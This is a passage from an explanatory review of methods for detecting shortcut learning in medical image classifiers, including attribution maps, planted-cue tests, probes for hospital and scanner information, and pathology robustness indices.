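Researchers also use attribution maps to show that a repair worked. In *A Lightweight Automatic Wildlife Recognition Model Design Method Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Grad-CAM highlighted the background for a model with ordinary training and the animal for a model trained on mixed images. The evidence is a set of example pictures, so it is hard to tell how typical the change was.

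### A seal detector tested with maps and deletion

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) did a more careful audit, measuring the maps and then checking them by altering the images. They trained a detector to find harbor seals in drone images from Glacier Bay National Park in Alaska, then mapped 76 test images with LayerCAM, HiResCAM and LIME. The first two are variants of Grad-CAM that keep more spatial detail. LIME hides random patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the detector's output.

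| Map | Strongly marked pixels inside seal boxes | Seal boxes containing the peak |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 67.7% | 94.7% |
| HiResCAM | 58.6% | 69.7% |
| LIME | 48.8% | 92.4% |

For the same detector, the three methods' estimates of how much of the evidence lies on the seals differ by almost 20 points. LIME might have scored even lower without the team's changes, which gave more weight to patches on or near a detected seal and suppressed distant ones.

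Zhou and colleagues then altered patches in and around each seal until the detector stopped detecting the seal or the search ended. Filling the patches with a plain color removed 97% of the detections, replacing them with noise removed 80%, and blurring them removed 21%. The researchers conclude that the detector relies on the seals' outlines and not on contextual shortcuts.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second does not follow from this test because the search considered only patches inside or right next to the seal's box. A detector that needs both a seal and the surrounding ice would also fail when the seal disappears. Zhou and colleagues warn that the edits, rather than the loss of the seal, may explain some of the missed detections.

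The team also meant to use the maps to diagnose errors. The detector sometimes mistook black ice for a seal, and the maps highlighted the ice. This adds little, because the detector's own box already marked the ice. The training data is more likely to explain these errors, since the team had removed photographs without a seal on floating ice.

### Planting a shortcut to test the maps

None of these audits had a known answer to check its maps against. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) provided one by training models to rely on a cue they had planted. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in training images of only one class. For example, the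 letters "MGH" marked the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

The researchers confirmed that each model used the cue by calculating a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many moved to the class that had carried it in training:

spurious score = P( model predicts the cue's class with the cue added | it predicted another class without it )

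If pasting the tag onto 100 X-rays of older children makes the model label 90 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. The score directly measures the model's reliance on the tag, because only the tag changes. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for a planted cue, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. Below, "faulty" refers to the spurious models.

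They then compared maps using structural similarity, a measure of visual resemblance that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Their measures cover three situations:

- **Known cue.** The faulty model's map for an image with the cue should resemble an ideal map that marks only the cue.
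- **Unknown cue.** An auditor who does not know about the cue may have only images without it. If the faulty model's maps for those images resemble a normal model's maps, nothing will look wrong.
- **False alarm.** A normal model's map should not mark the cue. One version of this measure compares it with the faulty model's map, and the other with the ideal map.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it traces the score back to the pixels.

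| Maps compared | Cue | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model and ideal map, cue present | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty model and ideal map, cue present | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Faulty and normal models, cue absent | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty and normal models, cue absent | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
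| Faulty and normal models, cue present | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and normal models, cue present | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Normal model and ideal map, cue present | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image but did not highlight the blurred background. The blur result is less certain, because an appendix table gives much higher similarities, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison. However, Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Yilun Zhou and three co-authors, who also found attribution maps ineffective for cues that people cannot easily see.

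In the last row, the normal models' maps resembled the ideal map of the tag almost as closely as the faulty models' maps did, even though the normal models hardly relied on the tag. For dog breeds, the normal model's gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better than the faulty model's did (0.76 compared with 0.71). A map that marks a hospital tag therefore does not show that the model uses the tag.

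Guided backpropagation found the tag best but also raised the most false alarms. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, suggests why. Maps from methods of this type hardly change when the network's later layers are reset to random weights. These methods partly redraw the sharp edges in the image, and a printed tag has many of them.

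When the images lacked the tag, the faulty and normal models' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, so the fault did leave some trace. This result is harder to interpret because two normal networks may also produce different maps, and an auditor usually has no normal version of a suspect model for comparison. The maps also could not highlight the missing tag.

### Testing for a concept instead of a place

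People can draw the wrong conclusion from maps even when the cue is easy to see. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trained networks on photographs with printed captions and showed maps of their predictions to 50 people. The networks relied much more on the picture than on the caption, but participants judged the caption more important for one network and saw no difference for another.

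The same paper introduced an alternative called TCAV, which tests a concept chosen by the user. The user collects images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag, and images that do not. A simple classifier is trained to separate the two groups using the network's internal features, which gives a direction in feature space that represents the tag. TCAV then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a given class.

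In the 2022 experiments, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not on the blur. It produced no false positives for normal models. Testing only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not reveal faulty models.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a similar limitation in tests with shortcuts planted at 11 different rates. TCAV scores for the real concepts did not correlate significantly with the loss of accuracy once the shortcut was gone (0.27 on one dataset and −0.42 on the other). An auditor therefore has to suspect a particular shortcut before using TCAV to find it.

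### Two hundred people judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious cues. Some participants saw only predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

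| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. The maps lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a deployment. A radiologist looking at X-rays might do better than these participants did with dogs, or might be more easily reassured by a map that marks a familiar structure.

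### Experiments with better results

The group's 2020 paper reported more favorable results for maps. Its classifier learned from images of birds placed against a sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, and it correctly labeled 97% of the backgrounds with no animal present. Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 kinds of map with a target based on the map of the background alone, and found similarities from 0.78 to 0.98. The cue was large, visible and present in every image, so the test was easier than finding an unknown tag. Even so, the 54 participants did not clearly reject the model, and their median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three kinds of map they saw.

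Some newer methods have also found planted tags. *Attri-Net* (2024) is an interpretable chest X-ray model that produces a summary image of the features it uses to detect each disease. After its creators added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of enlarged hearts, the text was clearly legible in the summary image for that condition. It was also faintly visible in the summary image for edema (fluid in the lung tissue), which often occurs with an enlarged heart. A reviewer can spot a tag in these summaries without having to choose an X-ray that contains it. But the summaries depend on the model's special design, so a hospital cannot use them to check an ordinary network it has already bought.

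*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) automates the search for shortcuts in models that combine images and text. It measures how much each contributes to a prediction and flags inputs where the balance is unusual. In chest X-rays with reports, a planted hospital token moved the main source of the prediction from the text to the image. The method flagged every image-shortcut case it evaluated and no shortcut-free inputs. But the X-ray groups started with only ten inputs each, and zero false alarms in ten would be consistent with a true rate of up to 26%. The method also needs a reference set of ordinary predictions. If every film from a hospital carried the token, relying on it would look normal there.

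### OSCAR and other comparisons across a dataset

OSCAR compares maps from three models over a whole dataset. Its creators, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, tested it on shortcuts linked to a person's sex, but the same steps could apply to a site:

1. Take the model under audit. Train a second model for the same task on data in which the suspected attribute does not predict the label, and a third to predict the attribute itself.
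2. Make a map from each model for every test image, divide it into regions, and rank the regions by their average attribution.
3. Take each region's median rank over all images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Remove from the audited model's ranking, and from the attribute model's, whatever the balanced model's ranking predicts. Then calculate the correlation between what remains of each.

The result is a partial correlation. A high value means the audited model emphasizes the same regions as the attribute model, beyond what the task alone would explain.

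Achara and colleagues trained networks to identify hair color in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In the most biased X-ray training set, only 50 of 10,000 films did not follow the link between sex and diagnosis. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three tasks. As they balanced the training data, the correlation fell toward zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the X-ray network's features about equally well in the most biased network (AUC 0.92) and the balanced one (AUC 0.91), so the correlation reflected something other than whether the features contained that information.

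The researchers also used the maps to reduce the influence of the suspicious regions inside the network. For faces, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst group from 21% to 75%, while randomly shifted maps left it at 21%. For X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and it fell slightly for a second network. The maps evidently located something the face classifier used, but the evidence that they did so for X-rays is much weaker.

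OSCAR's significance test probably overstates its certainty because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. Neighboring regions have similar values because Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over them. The method also assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image, which is reasonable for chest X-rays but false for pictures from different camera traps.

OSCAR also needs enough data to separate the attribute from the label. For pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH, a researcher could collect data from sick and healthy patients at both hospitals. Testing the model on that balanced set would reveal the harm without any maps, but OSCAR could also suggest where the cue lies. If all the positive cases come from one hospital, neither test is possible.

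A follow-up by Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, tested real differences between sites. The researchers kept a map for each image instead of one for the whole dataset, then sorted the maps into eight recurring patterns. In one of the five datasets, Camelyon17 (the tumor slides from five hospitals), they made the hospital group predict the label for about 97% of the training patches. On a balanced test, the resulting networks were 32 to 40 percentage points more accurate on the best combination of hospital group and diagnosis than on the worst.

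The patterns helped to find errors. On all five datasets, the fifth of test images that the method rated riskiest contained much more than a fifth of the errors. But the Camelyon17 maps were mostly diffuse for both the hospital cue and the tumor. Masking the regions that supposedly carried the hospital cue widened the accuracy gap instead of narrowing it. The masks themselves may have disturbed the network, but the result gives little reason to think the maps had isolated the cue.

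Another automated method compares two maps of the same prediction. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, Dammu and Shah (2023) trained a small extra model for each class to learn which features go with correct answers, then flagged images where those features differed from the Grad-CAM map. In one example, the classifier recognized a racquet by the tennis court. The method flagged roughly 35% to 40% of test images, but Dammu and Shah did not measure how many of these involved real shortcuts.

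They also warn that the extra model may treat a shortcut as a reliable feature if the data contain no counterexamples. This is a serious weakness when checking for location-bound shortcuts, because if one camera took all the pictures of a species, that camera's background is present every time the species is identified correctly.

### Contrast and noise have no single location

An attribution map assigns importance to locations in an image, but a scanner's contrast or noise affects the whole image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about color and contrast, which do not belong to any individual pixel.

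An attribution map can hide a cue that is spread across the whole image. Suppose a 500-pixel lesion and the overall brightness of the film each raise the log-odds of disease by 2. The film is 224 pixels square, or 50,176 pixels. If a method divides each contribution evenly among its pixels, a lesion pixel gets about 0.004 and every other pixel gets about 0.00004. On a color scale set by the brightest pixel, the rest of the film appears at about 1% of the lesion's intensity and looks blank, even though the film's brightness contributed as much to the diagnosis as the lesion did.

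Adding up the attribution across all pixels would reveal the problem, because only about half of it falls on the lesion. Counting only the strongly marked pixels, as the seal audit did, would miss it, because all of those pixels are on the lesion. The sum works here because the lesion is small. If the subject filled most of the image, most of the attribution for a diffuse cue would fall inside it too.

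### A map on the right place

A scanner's noise is also present inside the lungs, so a map that marks the lungs does not show whether the model used signs of disease or signs of the scanner. An attribution map for the glaucoma networks that responded to the size of the optic disc would be just as ambiguous. Grad-CAM adds further ambiguity because each cell in a deep network's last layer draws on a much larger area of the image than the patch it covers on the map. A bright cell over a coyote can therefore include information from the hillside behind it.

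Attribution maps can also distract people from checking whether a model relies on the background. In the user study of saliency maps, participants who saw maps more often mentioned the legs, tails and outlines of animals, while those without maps more often mentioned general features such as color and background.

A clean-looking attribution map is some evidence that the model does not rely on a compact, visible cue in the images examined. It provides almost no evidence about whether the model relies on a scanner effect or on a tag absent from those images. For example, the heatmaps cited in *CheXpedition* cannot rule out a shortcut that depends on a hospital's image processing.

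*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) argues that a map highlighting a skin lesion does not justify trust, but that a map clearly highlighting an irrelevant region could be a sign that the prediction should be ignored. The false alarms in the 2022 experiments weaken the second claim. A bright spot on a hospital tag is not enough to reject the model, but it is a good reason to paste the tag onto other films and count how many predictions change.

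## Measuring site information inside a model

An attribution map cannot show a scanner's contrast or noise, but both affect the numbers a network computes from an image. Researchers look for these effects with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal features. To train it, they need to know which site each image came from, but they don't have to alter any images or guess where the cue lies.

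### Training a probe

Probing a model for the site takes five steps:

1. Freeze the model so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run images from several sites through it and save the features from one layer, often several hundred numbers per image.
3. Train a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to name the site from the features of about 70% of the patients.
4. Test it on the other patients and calculate its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies at the individual sites.
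5. Correct the result for chance.

For the last step, Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, uses this formula, where K is the number of sites:

score = max(0, (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K))

A score of 0 means the accuracy is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. A balanced accuracy of 60% gives a score of 0.20 with two sites, where guessing would reach 50%, but 0.52 with six.

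A probe can use only the features that the frozen model already computes, whereas the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognize hospitals could learn new features for that purpose.

### Present, readable and used

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, separate three claims that people often confuse. The site is present in the features if knowing the features reveals anything about the site. It is readable if a given kind of probe can predict it from the features accurately enough. The model uses the site if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the model's output. A high probe score shows only that the site is present and readable.

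Two examples show why the claims differ. Suppose *M* is a random number from a bell curve centered on zero, and a model stores only *M*² as a feature. The feature contains information about *M*, but no probe, however complex, can recover the sign. Its best guess for *M* is always zero, the same as without the feature. Now suppose a model stores two unrelated numbers, *M* and *Z*, and bases its answer only on the sign of *Z*. A probe can read *M* perfectly, yet changing *M* never changes the answer.

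If the features entering the last layer contained no information about the site, the output could not reveal the site either. But a probe can miss site information that is present, because it may take a more flexible classifier to read it or there may be too little data. Su and Zhang probed a video classifier for a drone's radial velocity and found a correlation of only 0.08. With their data, a correlation would have to be about 0.60 for the test to detect it 80% of the time, so the low result is weak evidence that the features lacked this information. They confirmed this limit by adding artificial signals of known strength to the features and checking which ones the probe detected. A hospital could do the same before trusting a probe that finds no trace of the scanner.

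### Brain scans and two controls

A high score can also mislead people about where the site information came from. Rahbar probed three copies of SwinUNETR, a network for 3D medical images. One was trained on about 41,000 brain scans, another was trained on CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random weights. The test scans came from six different sites in each of ABIDE-I and ABIDE-II, two collections of brain MRI from autism studies. The table gives the chance-corrected site scores from each network's deepest layer.

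| Input to the probe | ABIDE-I | ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|
| Features from the network trained on brain scans | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Features from the network trained on CT scans | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Features from the untrained network | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| The image itself, shrunk to 12 voxels a side | 0.95 | – |

The shrunken image contains only 1,728 voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. Like pixel shuffling, shrinking destroys most of the anatomy. Sex was much harder to predict from the same small images, with a score of 0.33.

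The untrained network identified sites just as well as the network trained on brain scans (first row), so training can't be the main explanation for the first row's result. The shrunken image shows that the network's architecture wasn't needed either, since the site was already easy to read from the scans.

Here, even an untrained network passes on the site information, so a developer would have to change the scans or remove the information from the features. Cleaner training data might have been enough if training had created the information.

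Scores this close to 1 leave little room for improvement, so the experiment cannot rule out that training sometimes strengthens site information. The scans had also had little preprocessing, with no skull removal or head alignment, so part of the signal may come from how each site positioned its patients in the frame. Recorded differences in who was scanned explain little of the signal. When Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features, the site scores kept at least 95% of their value.

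Researchers need both controls because their results can differ. In recordings of brain activity from many of the same people, the site score was 0.81 for the raw data but only 0.36 after five untrained layers. Researchers should also repeat each probe on many random splits of the data. On one split, training seemed to help predict age, sex or diagnosis in five of 30 comparisons, but after averaging over 50 splits, it seemed to help in only one, and the intervals for that comparison overlapped.

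### Tumor slides from 141 institutions

Training on cancer types seems to have strengthened the site information in a network's features for pathology slides. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks with the same architecture on 8,579 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that many pathology models learn from. DenseNet was trained on everyday photographs, and KimiaNet was then trained further to name the cancer type on TCGA slides. The table gives the accuracy of a small network trained to name the institution from DenseNet's or KimiaNet's features.

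| Institutions | DenseNet | KimiaNet |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 largest contributors | 70% | 86% |
| The others | 53% | 75% |

DenseNet serves as a control here, much like Rahbar's untrained network. It had not been trained on tissue slides, so its 70% score shows how easily a general-purpose network can pick up differences between institutions. The score was 16 points higher with training on cancer types.

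But about 57 of the 141 institutions contributed only one type of cancer, so a network that recognized the cancer could often narrow down the institution. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within each cancer type, and KimiaNet's features still did better for every type, by 14 points on average.

TCGA's own site codes are poor labels for anyone repeating this work. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that each code identifies a combination of institution and cancer type. A probe could therefore predict the code partly from the cancer type. Dehkharghanian and colleagues first merged the codes by institution.

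They conclude that KimiaNet used the institution as a shortcut to the cancer type, which is plausible, but the probe doesn't prove it. Training on stained tissue could make a network more sensitive to all staining differences, whether or not its cancer classifier uses them.

Their image-search experiment gives more direct evidence of harm. A pathologist might use image search to find earlier cases that resemble a new one. The researchers searched 40 prostate cancer slides, 10 of them from the University of Pittsburgh, for the five slides most similar to each Pittsburgh slide. Of the 50 results, 43 also came from Pittsburgh, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The search ranks slides by the distance between their features, so features that cluster by hospital change which cases the pathologist sees.

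### The Robustness Index

To measure this kind of clustering, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced the Robustness Index in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. For every image patch, they found the *k* other patches with the most similar features, with *k* set to 50. They then added up the matches over all patches:

R = (neighbors with the same cancer type) / (neighbors from the same medical center)

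If, on average, 30 of a patch's 50 neighbors share its cancer type and 40 share its center, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. The index has no upper limit, because the denominator can be much smaller than the numerator.

The test used 2,000 TCGA patches covering five cancer types and five centers. Virchow2, at 1.2, was the only one of the ten models to score above 1. The others listed in the table below scored between 0.74 and 0.93. A linear classifier identified the center from Phikon-v2's features with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type.

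Even a model that produced random numbers would score about 1 on this dataset, because two randomly chosen patches share a cancer type 21% of the time and a center 21% of the time. The index shows whether information about cancer type or center dominates the features, but not how much of either they contain.

De Jong and colleagues also checked whether the clustering caused errors. They classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbors, then looked at the neighbors responsible for each wrong answer. With five centers, about 20% of these neighbors would come from the patch's own center by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from that center. This kind of classifier clearly uses the center information that can be read from the features, though a classifier trained on the same features could learn to give it less weight.

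PathoROB, a larger benchmark, changed the formula. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 models with it on 28 biological classes from 34 medical centers. The new index ignores neighbors that match on both class and center, or on neither:

index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbors of the same class from other centers, and OS counts neighbors of other classes from the same center. The index runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 when the two counts are equal. Ebbert and Della Corte report scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for the 20 models. The top score corresponds to about seven SO neighbors for every OS neighbor, and the bottom score to slightly more OS than SO neighbors.

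So a score of 0.9 on the original index means the center slightly dominates, while 0.9 on PathoROB's index means biology strongly dominates. Even scores from the original formula aren't comparable if the number of neighbors differs. For example, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25 neighbors instead of 50.

The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), reports robustness problems in all 20 models and tests how these problems affect predictions. In an example from analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples.

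### Fine-tuning the center signal away

In 2026, two groups tried to remove the center signal from pathology models by training them further. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. The table compares its results for four of these models with the original index.

| Model | Original index, no upper limit | PathoROB index, 0 to 1 | PathoROB index after fine-tuning |
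|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Scores differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On the lymph-node slides in PathoROB, Phikon-v2 scored 0.019 before fine-tuning, which means about 50 OS neighbors for every SO neighbor. Fine-tuning raised the score to 0.70, although the training data had not included those five centers. Most models also did as well or better on other pathology tasks after fine-tuning.

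That paper does not describe its fine-tuning method, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* fully describes one with similar results. The method uses images of matching tissue locations under many combinations of scanner and stain. In each exercise, the network receives a patch from one combination and must find the matching location among 900 patches from another. All 900 share a scanner and stain, so the network can identify the match only from the tissue. The method raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, to between 0.84 and 0.91.

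These gains may be slightly too optimistic, because the researchers used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep. The models also became better at matching tissue across scanners and stains left out of training, which did not affect that choice, but several became less well calibrated on other tasks. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) instead trained with strongly altered images and report fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

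*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* acknowledges that a higher index does not guarantee that diagnoses will remain accurate at a new hospital. The index describes which patches have similar features, and a classifier trained on those features could still use a small difference between centers.

A model whose features reveal an image's source can also perform better on new images. Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven models on nine prostate slides. The slide was easiest to identify from HistoEncoder's features (90.3% accuracy), but HistoEncoder also graded patches from unseen slides most accurately (59.7%). Virchow2 scored lower on both measures (81.0% and 47.2%). Nine slides from one hospital are too few to establish a general rule, and HistoEncoder was the only one of the seven models trained specifically on prostate tissue, which may have improved both its scores.

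### Changing how much a model encodes

Researchers can test whether a model uses information that a probe can read by making that information easier or harder to read and checking whether the model's errors change with it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this with patients' ages in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in NIH chest X-rays and gave each network a second output that predicted age. They then varied how that output affected the shared features, which encouraged the features to carry more information about age in some settings and less in others.

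This produced 125 networks for each dataset. For each network, the researchers measured how accurately a probe could predict age and how much the diagnostic error rates varied with age. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those with less age information should have more equal error rates across ages. The probe's error in years rises as age information falls, so a shortcut should produce a negative correlation in the table between the probe's error and the variation in diagnostic error rates.

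| Task and training data | Difference in average age between groups | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid, balanced data | Close to zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne in skin images | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

Brown and colleagues compared networks trained on the biased and balanced datasets, choosing ones from which a probe could predict age equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 47% per decade of age in the networks trained on biased data, but by only 1.6% in those trained on balanced data. The probe scores alone would not have shown this difference.

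The acne result is less clear. Brown and colleagues found no shortcut there, although the networks encoded age strongly and performed unequally. But the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, and the two p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

The method assumes that adjusting the age output changes only the information about age. If the adjustment also weakens the signs of disease, that may be why the errors change. The researchers also need networks that vary widely in how strongly they encode age, and enough patients to measure the error rates reliably. The result applies to a training method, so a buyer cannot use it to certify a single finished model from a vendor.

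A developer could run the same test using hospital instead of age and compare error rates between hospitals. The test would need patients with and without the disease from every hospital.

### Comparing the weights of two classifiers

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* tests a finished model without training a whole family of networks. The last layer of most classifiers gives each feature a weight for each diagnosis. These weights form a vector, the direction in feature space that most increases the score for that diagnosis. A linear probe for the scanner has a weight vector too. The method compares the two by their cosine, after discarding directions in which the images hardly vary:

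cosine = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

A cosine near 0 between two classifiers' weight vectors means that they weight the features in unrelated ways, while a cosine near 1 or −1 means that they depend on nearly the same combination of features. In a network that identified fetal body parts in ultrasound images, a probe could identify the scanner with an AUC of 0.91. But the cosines between the weight vectors for body parts and those for scanners were close to 0, which suggests that the network made little use of information about the scanner.

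The researchers then trained networks on data in which most images of each body part came from one scanner. As expected, the cosines rose, especially in a network trained to predict both body part and scanner. But the networks' accuracy stayed about the same, so there was no independent evidence that they had begun to rely on the scanner.

A high cosine can also be a false positive. In the biased data, the body part predicts the scanner well, so the scanner probe may have learned to recognize anatomy. The paper acknowledges that the cosine cannot show which task relies on the other's features. Training the scanner probe on balanced data would reduce this problem.

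A low cosine can also mislead, because a diagnosis score can shift with the scanner even when the cosine between the diagnosis and the scanner probe is 0. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 among images from the same scanner, and switching to another scanner raises the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 1. The best linear probe for the scanner uses only the second feature, because the first adds no information about the scanner once the second is known. A diagnosis based only on the first feature would therefore have a cosine of 0 with the probe, yet its score would shift by half a standard deviation when the scanner changed.

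The method can therefore miss a model's dependence on the scanner, even when it correctly shows that the model and the probe use different features. It also works only on the final linear step. In a model for predicting preterm birth, it gave a strong cosine with birth weight, but the paper rightly dismisses that result as meaningless because the probe could barely predict birth weight.

### Combining many detectors

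Each of these methods can miss some shortcuts, so *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detectors in one software package. The user supplies a model's features, the diagnoses and a label such as sex or race, and the package counts how many detectors flag a possible shortcut. The label could also be the hospital. The main assumption is that agreement between detectors is better evidence than any single result.

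Agreement among detectors is useful only if they don't raise alarms when there is no shortcut. Cajas and colleagues tested 12 detectors on random data with no shortcut, and three raised an alarm every time. On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, five of 13 detectors flagged race, but without those three the count falls to two of ten. Those two were probably a clustering method and a frequency test. The frequency test also raised an alarm every time on random data with 512 features per image, and at least one of the X-ray models has 768. The evidence for a race shortcut may therefore come from a single detector.

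Probes detected sex easily in these X-ray models but missed race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that information about race is spread across the features in a more complicated way. If so, a simple probe can miss information that is present, though the false alarms make it hard to be sure. Cajas and colleagues also caution that finding an attribute in the features does not show that a model relies on it.

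### The cost of removing site information

If a model's features reveal the site, a developer may want to remove that information as a precaution. Rahbar tried this by training a site classifier on brain-scan features, removing the directions it used, and repeating the process. The site score fell from 0.94 to 0.07. Balanced accuracy for predicting sex at new sites rose from 0.58 to 0.63, but the gain was not significant.

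Removing the site directions greatly reduced accuracy on a different task, outlining brain structures. Rahbar had trained a second network to do this from the frozen features. At sites left out of its training, its Dice score was 0.84. This score measures overlap with the reference outlines, and 1 is a perfect match. After Rahbar removed the site directions from all five stages of the frozen network, the score fell to 0.18 overall and from 0.83 to 0.004 for the hippocampus. Removing the same number of random directions left the overall score at 0.83, so the site directions must also have carried information about anatomy.

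Retraining the second network after the removal might have recovered some of this loss. But the original score of 0.84 shows that the removal was unnecessary here, since the outlines were good at new sites even though the site was almost perfectly readable. That score may be somewhat too high, because the reference outlines came from software designed to handle different scanners.

Removing site information is especially risky when disease rates differ between sites. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, for example, so real signs of pneumonia help identify the hospital. Deleting everything that distinguishes the two hospitals would also delete some of the evidence for pneumonia.

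Repeat scans of the same slides avoid much of this problem, but most hospitals don't have them. A statistical method called ComBat can adjust for the site while preserving differences linked to the diagnosis. In Rahbar's data, autism was tied to the site. ComBat did better than deletion there, though neither method improved predictions significantly. Like OSCAR, ComBat needs data from sick and healthy patients at the same hospitals.

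## Several tests applied to the same COVID-19 X-ray models

In many early COVID-19 X-ray datasets, no source supplied both sick and healthy patients, so neither ComBat nor OSCAR would have worked on them. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on such data and tested the networks in several ways, so we can compare what each test revealed (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

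### When the source gives away the diagnosis

The team built two datasets. The mixed dataset imitated those used to train popular COVID-19 models. The Valencia dataset looked less likely to contain shortcuts, because all its X-rays came from one region of Spain and had been published by a single research group.

| Dataset | Films with COVID-19 | Films without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 408, from scientific publications and websites | 112,120, from the NIH Clinical Center |
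| Valencia | 1,596, from several hospitals in the region | 96,270, from one hospital in the region |

These are the totals before the team removed side views and films of patients lying down.

In both datasets, one source has no positive films and the other has no negative ones, so a classifier that recognized the source and ignored the lungs could reach an AUC of 1. This also makes the site term in the log-odds formula infinite. Training therefore keeps pushing a network to rely more on the source.

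When each source has films with only one diagnosis, some remedies also become impossible. Nobody can build a matched test set, because that requires both diagnoses from the same source. Training a network to ignore the source doesn't work either, because the network would also have to ignore whatever separates the positive films from the negative ones.

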